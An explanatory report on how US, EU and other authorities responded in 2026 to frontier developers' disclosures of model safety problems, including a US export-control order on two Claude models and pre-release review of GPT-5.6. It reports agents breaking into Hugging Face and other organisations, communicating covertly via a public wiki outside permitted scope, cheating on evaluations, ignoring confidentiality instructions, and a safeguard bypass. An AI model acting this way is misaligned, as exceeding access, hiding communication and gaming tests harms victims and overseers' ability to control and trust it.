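# How regulators respond when frontier AI developers disclose safety problems in their own models

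## What developers disclose and which authorities can act

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. During 2026 all four acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. They made some of these admissions to governments and some only to the public, and a few came after a journalist or outside researcher had already found the story. Authorities in the United States, the European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom then had to decide what to ask the companies, who should ask, and whether the answers should affect the release of the next model.

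Here, a disclosure is a developer's own account of a safety problem in its model, given to an authority or to the public. An incident report is a disclosure that the developer files with an authority, whether or not the law requires it, and often the law does not. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), written for a Washington think tank at the end of November, found no US federal statute that clearly requires a company to report such an incident. It concluded that companies were largely deciding how, when and what to report.

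### Three kinds of disclosure

The most familiar kind of disclosure concerns misuse. Safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions, but a determined user can sometimes get past them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model Claude into taking part in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Such cases involve a human culprit, whom police and intelligence services know how to investigate.

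A model can also misbehave when no user is trying to make it do so. An out-of-scope action is one that the model's task or instructions did not authorise. It is also a containment failure if the model reaches systems outside the test environment meant to hold it. A model with legitimate internet access may take out-of-scope actions online without any containment failure. Criminal law is hard to apply to these events. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and when a model acts by itself prosecutors have no obvious person to charge.

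Finally, a developer may disclose a dangerous capability found in testing before any incident has occurred. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites the capabilities of the company's forthcoming model, Astra, as a reason for tightening its security, separate from any incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra also showed a substantial drop in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Findings like these raise the question of whether the model should be released, and to whom, but they give an authority nothing to investigate in the ordinary sense.

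One event can belong under more than one heading. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was reporting an out-of-scope action, but it also treated the break-in as a finding about capability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had already measured models' growing ability to sustain long cyber operations, and OpenAI inferred from the incident that this ability carried over to real systems.

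### Why models act out of scope before release

Most of the 2026 incidents happened in training or test runs, with versions of the models that customers could not buy. This is mainly because developers who want to find the upper limit of a model's ability to attack computer systems turn off the filters that would block such work in the public product, then give the model a hacking exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this explanation. The method makes sense as measurement, but it means that the least restrained version of a model runs inside the company. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic conceded that the practice is safe only if the test environment actually contains the model.

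Training adds to the problem because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model can learn that cheating earns the reward too. OpenAI found that one training run for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which became more frequent during the run. Its agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

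Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary research, where the same tendencies can surface. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes one such model at OpenAI, which ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. No law had required the company to act, but it withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and then returned it to internal use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and killing people on the ground. A rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not cover the risks of using it internally before then.

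### The main incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of them, and the events leading up to it spanned more than a month. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a second team found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage. The people leading the response did not know what the earlier observations meant, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

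Starting on 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, which the platform announced on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed the connection on 21 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data but found that the agents had used accounts on four other services.

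The best figures for the scale of the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three outside investigators were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

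The investigation gives reasonable support for the counts, but its scope was limited. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged in the text. However, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier episodes in training and the following week, when agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those periods. Jackson and Ford add that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and that the volume of material forced them to use another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the incident, for much of the reading.

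David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the weakness is structural, because groups like METR need the developers' goodwill to keep their access. Cotra, one of the investigators, has similarly argued that outsiders should not have to depend on a company's willingness to invite them.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases of a Claude model entering a real organisation's systems. Anthropic sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 outside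 systems. All three cases happened during exercises built by Irregular, a testing contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did.

In July Anthropic judged the events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between what a model does and what its developer intends. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew much of its July explanation, which it now thought had relied too heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. Closer study suggested that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic also signed an agreement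 with METR for an eight-week outside investigation, which the two can extend, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As written, those terms are much better than the ones OpenAI gave.

By early August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests run by Irregular. Google's Gemini model had also entered the systems of three companies in May, during another Irregular exercise. Irregular said that it notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A spokesperson said that Google had notified authorities. In Eastern Eye's *How did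 Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google said that Gemini stopped in each case once it had identified the targets as real, that the companies suffered no harm, and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Google's account may be right, but Anthropic said something similar about its own models in July and changed its position after six weeks of further work.

Outside researchers brought the German case to light. On 4 September, four members of the Nightingale collective published evidence that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki as a message board, largely to share answers and ways of cheating on their tests. DseWiki is a little-used German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color gives the researchers' count as 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July; other outlets put the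 number of messages as high as 18,000. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. Their posting was therefore an out-of-scope action, but it did not involve the kind of containment failure seen at Hugging Face.

OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The company did not say when it had learned of the episode, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The researchers noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which is suggestive but not proof. Other sites were probably affected too. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, saw hints of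 other affected wikis on the day of publication, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had found further sites within a week.

No public authority discovered any of these four cases. The victim caught one, the developer found another through its own search, volunteers found the third, and a contractor's notice and a newspaper revealed the fourth. Governments did not always hear promptly, either. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Early accounts also tend to need correction, so an authority that acts on the first report is often relying on information that is later revised. OpenAI at first called the stronger model in the Hugging Face attack a "pre-release" model, then said a week later that it had never meant to release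 the model. It also described the agents as looking for test answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

### From a telephone call to a fine

An authority's mildest option is to talk to the company. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on DseWiki and said that officials were in close contact with the firm. He would not say when the report had arrived. Informal contact takes little effort and can start at once, but a company may decline to answer. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to tell them.

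A request for information is harder to ignore. It is a formal demand for documents or answers, and the first step of enforcement under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can issue these requests. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, after all four of the incidents described above, and by 1 September the Commission had confirmed that requests had gone to more than 30 providers. A provider risks a fine for sending false or incomplete answers, whatever the underlying incident turns out to have been.

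If documents do not settle the matter, the Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. Fines for providers of general-purpose models reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €35 million ceiling that press reports sometimes quote applies to a separate tier, for banned uses of AI. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, the 3% limit applies, but a restriction on selling the model could well cost more than the fine.

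Few public bodies have all of these powers, and those that know most about the models tend to have the weakest ones. UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Their staff can find problems that a developer has missed or has not yet reported. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the model had internet access by design. UK AISI can publish and advise, but it has no power to block a model. An enforcement body such as the AI Office can impose penalties under a statute, but it relies heavily on developers and testers for the facts.

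Some offices receive safety disclosures but have little power to act on them. California's SB 53, the only one of three state AI safety laws in force in 2026, requires the largest developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter. According to Transformer, a single science adviser reviews them. The adviser can alert the state attorney general, but the office cannot order a company to change anything, and the reports stay private. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said the state laws make companies publish more about their safety practices but set no minimum standard for those practices.

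Almost no authority has a statutory power to license models, as a medicines agency licenses drugs before they can be sold. The EU Act imposes duties on providers and punishes breaches, but developers don't need the AI Office's permission to launch a model. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require permission either. A government that wants a say before launch has to rely on pre-release review, in which officials test or discuss a model before its general release, often with the developer's consent. The review may end in clearance, a formal or informal signal that the release may go ahead. American officials who wanted to hold back a model in 2026 had no licensing statute to use, so they had to look for another source of authority.

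## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide that night. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

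Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government, which led to the order. Anthropic did not report the problem and disputed the finding, so the case contrasts with self-disclosure.

### Four days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use such models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look like harmful cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company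 set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

The government knew about the launch in advance. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials and UK AISI were among the testers who had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told officials about the release date several times and that nobody had objected. The pre-release review system set up by an executive order of 2 June was voluntary, and agencies had until August to work out its details, so none of this amounted to binding clearance.

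Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted to do.

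Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the government. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon had little obvious reason to damage Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. Two days after the shutdown, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

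Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, said that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, Tom's Hardware reported. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

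### How a control on foreign nationals became a worldwide recall

The letter required a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The requirement therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

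Anthropic blocked everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time and the order took effect at once, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. Phasing in the restrictions more slowly would still have been difficult, because many businesses had connected Fable 5 to their own software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a foreign employee of an American firm could use the model indirectly through one of those connections. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, so the order mainly extended the restrictions to people in allied countries and foreign nationals in the United States.

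Some evidence suggests that officials wanted this result. According to a reporter's post about his own story, which the site Backlist reproduces, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." This is thin sourcing for a private conversation, but it fits the earlier demand, which by Anthropic's account was to take the models down altogether.

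The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the order as an "is informed" letter. BIS can use these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, without consulting the public first. It had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

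Both grounds have problems when applied to a model that people use over the internet. The regulations control technology, and the part of a model that most resembles a controlled technology is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Customers send requests and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule also concerns named countries, whereas the order covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians.

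The government's best argument in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities, it begins to look like a transfer of technology. But the same essay notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can laboriously recover the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of reverse engineering. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some dangerous outputs might be controlled technology because they contain information needed to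 build or use a regulated item. That theory would support controls on particular outputs. He thought that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, so the legal question depended on the disputed facts.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Commerce could therefore send the same kind of letter to another developer with no ruling against such letters.

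### What ended the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the first talks stalled within two days. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June in a second letter, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the users were organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

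Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model, since it now had a list of names, but less sense if it was worried about the bypass, which concerned Fable 5 and its public users. On the same day, OpenAI limited the preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

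Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Although the formal controls were gone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to Mythos 5, the stronger version, among Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

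The main technical change was a retrained classifier. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The change also led Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist an unreported bypass.

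Researchers at CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic's post, the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI does not seem to have published its own test methods or results. If the researchers thought highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June, the case for an emergency order was weaker than officials had claimed, and the new classifier can explain only part of the decision to lift the order.

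The other part was probably Anthropic's promises about future models. The letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, without elaborating. Anthropic's post of 30 June is more specific:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
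- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, hand over the new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing capacity for testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. Neither side published an agreement making them conditions of reinstatement, and Axios found it unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied Commerce. The second commitment matters most for disclosure because Anthropic promised to report significant bypasses itself. In June, the government had heard about a bypass from one of Anthropic's investors.

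That leaves open which bypasses are significant. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score near the bottom on the first criterion. The other three are harder for outsiders to judge because they depend on details that only a few people have seen.

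### Whether the evidence justified a recall

The government's case began with Anthropic's own repeated warnings that models of the Mythos class had hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of that class, to the public and relied on safeguards alone to keep ordinary users from those abilities. Researchers bypassed the safeguards within days. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. Another security researcher had claimed a bypass as well. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had issued the control reluctantly. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

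Anthropic replied that the bypass had not exposed anything special. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests, and its account had changed. In its 12 June statement, it described only a few minor flaws that were already known and did not mention the exploit code.

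Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the model for help that any defender would want. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* notes, but they argued that other available models could do so too and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

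An administration official responded to the comparison with other models by saying that none of them reached the bar Mythos had set. A bypass of GPT-5.5 gives an attacker only that model's abilities, while a complete bypass of Fable 5 would give an attacker something close to Mythos 5. This is a serious objection that tests on weaker models cannot fully answer. Those tests show that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary, but not how much further a patient attacker could have gone. However, nobody has publicly shown a bypass that reached Mythos-level abilities, and Anthropic said that no tester had found a way to unlock a wide range of them. The public evidence would have supported an urgent investigation, perhaps with a short pause while Anthropic repaired the classifier, but it does not support treating the bypass itself as proof of a cyber weapon.

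Officials may also have asked for something impossible. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, although many specialists believe every current model is vulnerable to some technique. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop new releases across the industry. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, wrote in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, that developers were deluding themselves if they believed in a permanent technical fix. He also thought overly strict controls would drive buyers to foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to build them.

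The order's focus on one company also raised the suspicion that it was a reprisal. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. This does not prove that the order was a reprisal, and Jassy's call is enough to explain its timing. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could instead have listed the models under a temporary control category with technical thresholds, so that every developer would have known which capabilities were subject to control.

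In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress put 12 questions to Lutnick, seeking the missing reasoning (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to rescind the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

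Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. This addresses the regulation but not the question about the 2018 Act. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

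The evaluation Kessler described does not appear to be public. CAISI had about a day to assess the danger if it did so between Jassy's call on 11 June and the letter the next afternoon, and any older assessment could not have covered Amazon's finding. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, did not describe the threat, and Anthropic said the government had given it the evidence verbally. Most of the public argument over Amazon's report relied on descriptions by people with a stake in it. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, a security vendor's summary, adds that BIS published no rule or order describing the directive, and that the threshold of evidence and any route of appeal remained undisclosed.

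Critics also objected that the order undercut a policy only ten days old. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had just chosen voluntary review and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

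## The US review of GPT-5.6 before its release

Kessler was referring to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The first large test was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was ready before agencies had finished writing the procedure.

### What the executive order offers

The order applies to any "covered frontier model" but leaves agencies to work out which models those are. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), they must first build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and then set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Because the definition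 considers only cyber capability, it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order sets no interval between the partners receiving the model and its public launch.

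The length of access had been disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, explains that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. It gave the lead roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but Commerce did most of the visible work on GPT-5.6.

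The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot appeal under the order. It has no provision for developers to report out-of-scope actions or containment failures during training and testing. The closest provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Agencies had 60 days to produce the framework, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August.

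### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government already had a way to test unreleased models. CAISI, the testing centre at the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

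Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and assessments after release. In its announcement, NIST presents the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to delay a launch.

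### From the first briefings to the launch

OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

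Altman told his staff about the limited preview the same day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. He hoped a general release would follow a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on 26 June. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable and Terra and Luna are cheaper. Roughly 20 partners had access, according to Quartz, and OpenAI did not name them. CAISI ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, citing one unnamed source, that the administration had approved the release. Late that night OpenAI announced that it would make all three models generally available on 9 July, and it did. The preview had lasted 13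 days, and the deadline for the framework was still more than three weeks away.

### Who decided, and on what evidence

A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's ban on mandatory licensing. However, OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. In a television interview on launch day (transcript in CNBC, 2026), the interviewer asked Altman about the "government approval process". Altman did not dispute the term, and he named Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as the people he had worked with.

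Both accounts can be true if officials never issued a formal decision but OpenAI would not launch without their agreement. Informal agreement of that kind is still clearance, and OpenAI had good reason to wait for it after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before the preview. It is less certain which official gave it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* credits the Commerce Department, but Axios' source referred only to the administration.

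Accounts also differ on how the partners were chosen. Altman's memo described government approval of each customer. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. In Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company said it sent names and officials gave feedback. This amounts to approval if the company will not admit a customer without favourable feedback. It is unclear whether officials rejected anyone.

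CAISI does not appear to have published its results, so most of the public evidence about the model's risks came from OpenAI. OpenAI rated Sol below the "Critical" level for cyber under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for methods that would bypass the safeguards across many different requests. Outside experts searched for such methods by hand and continued during the preview.

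These results supported a release with strong safeguards, but a reviewer still had much to examine. OpenAI rated Sol as competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of cyber-attack skill, and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

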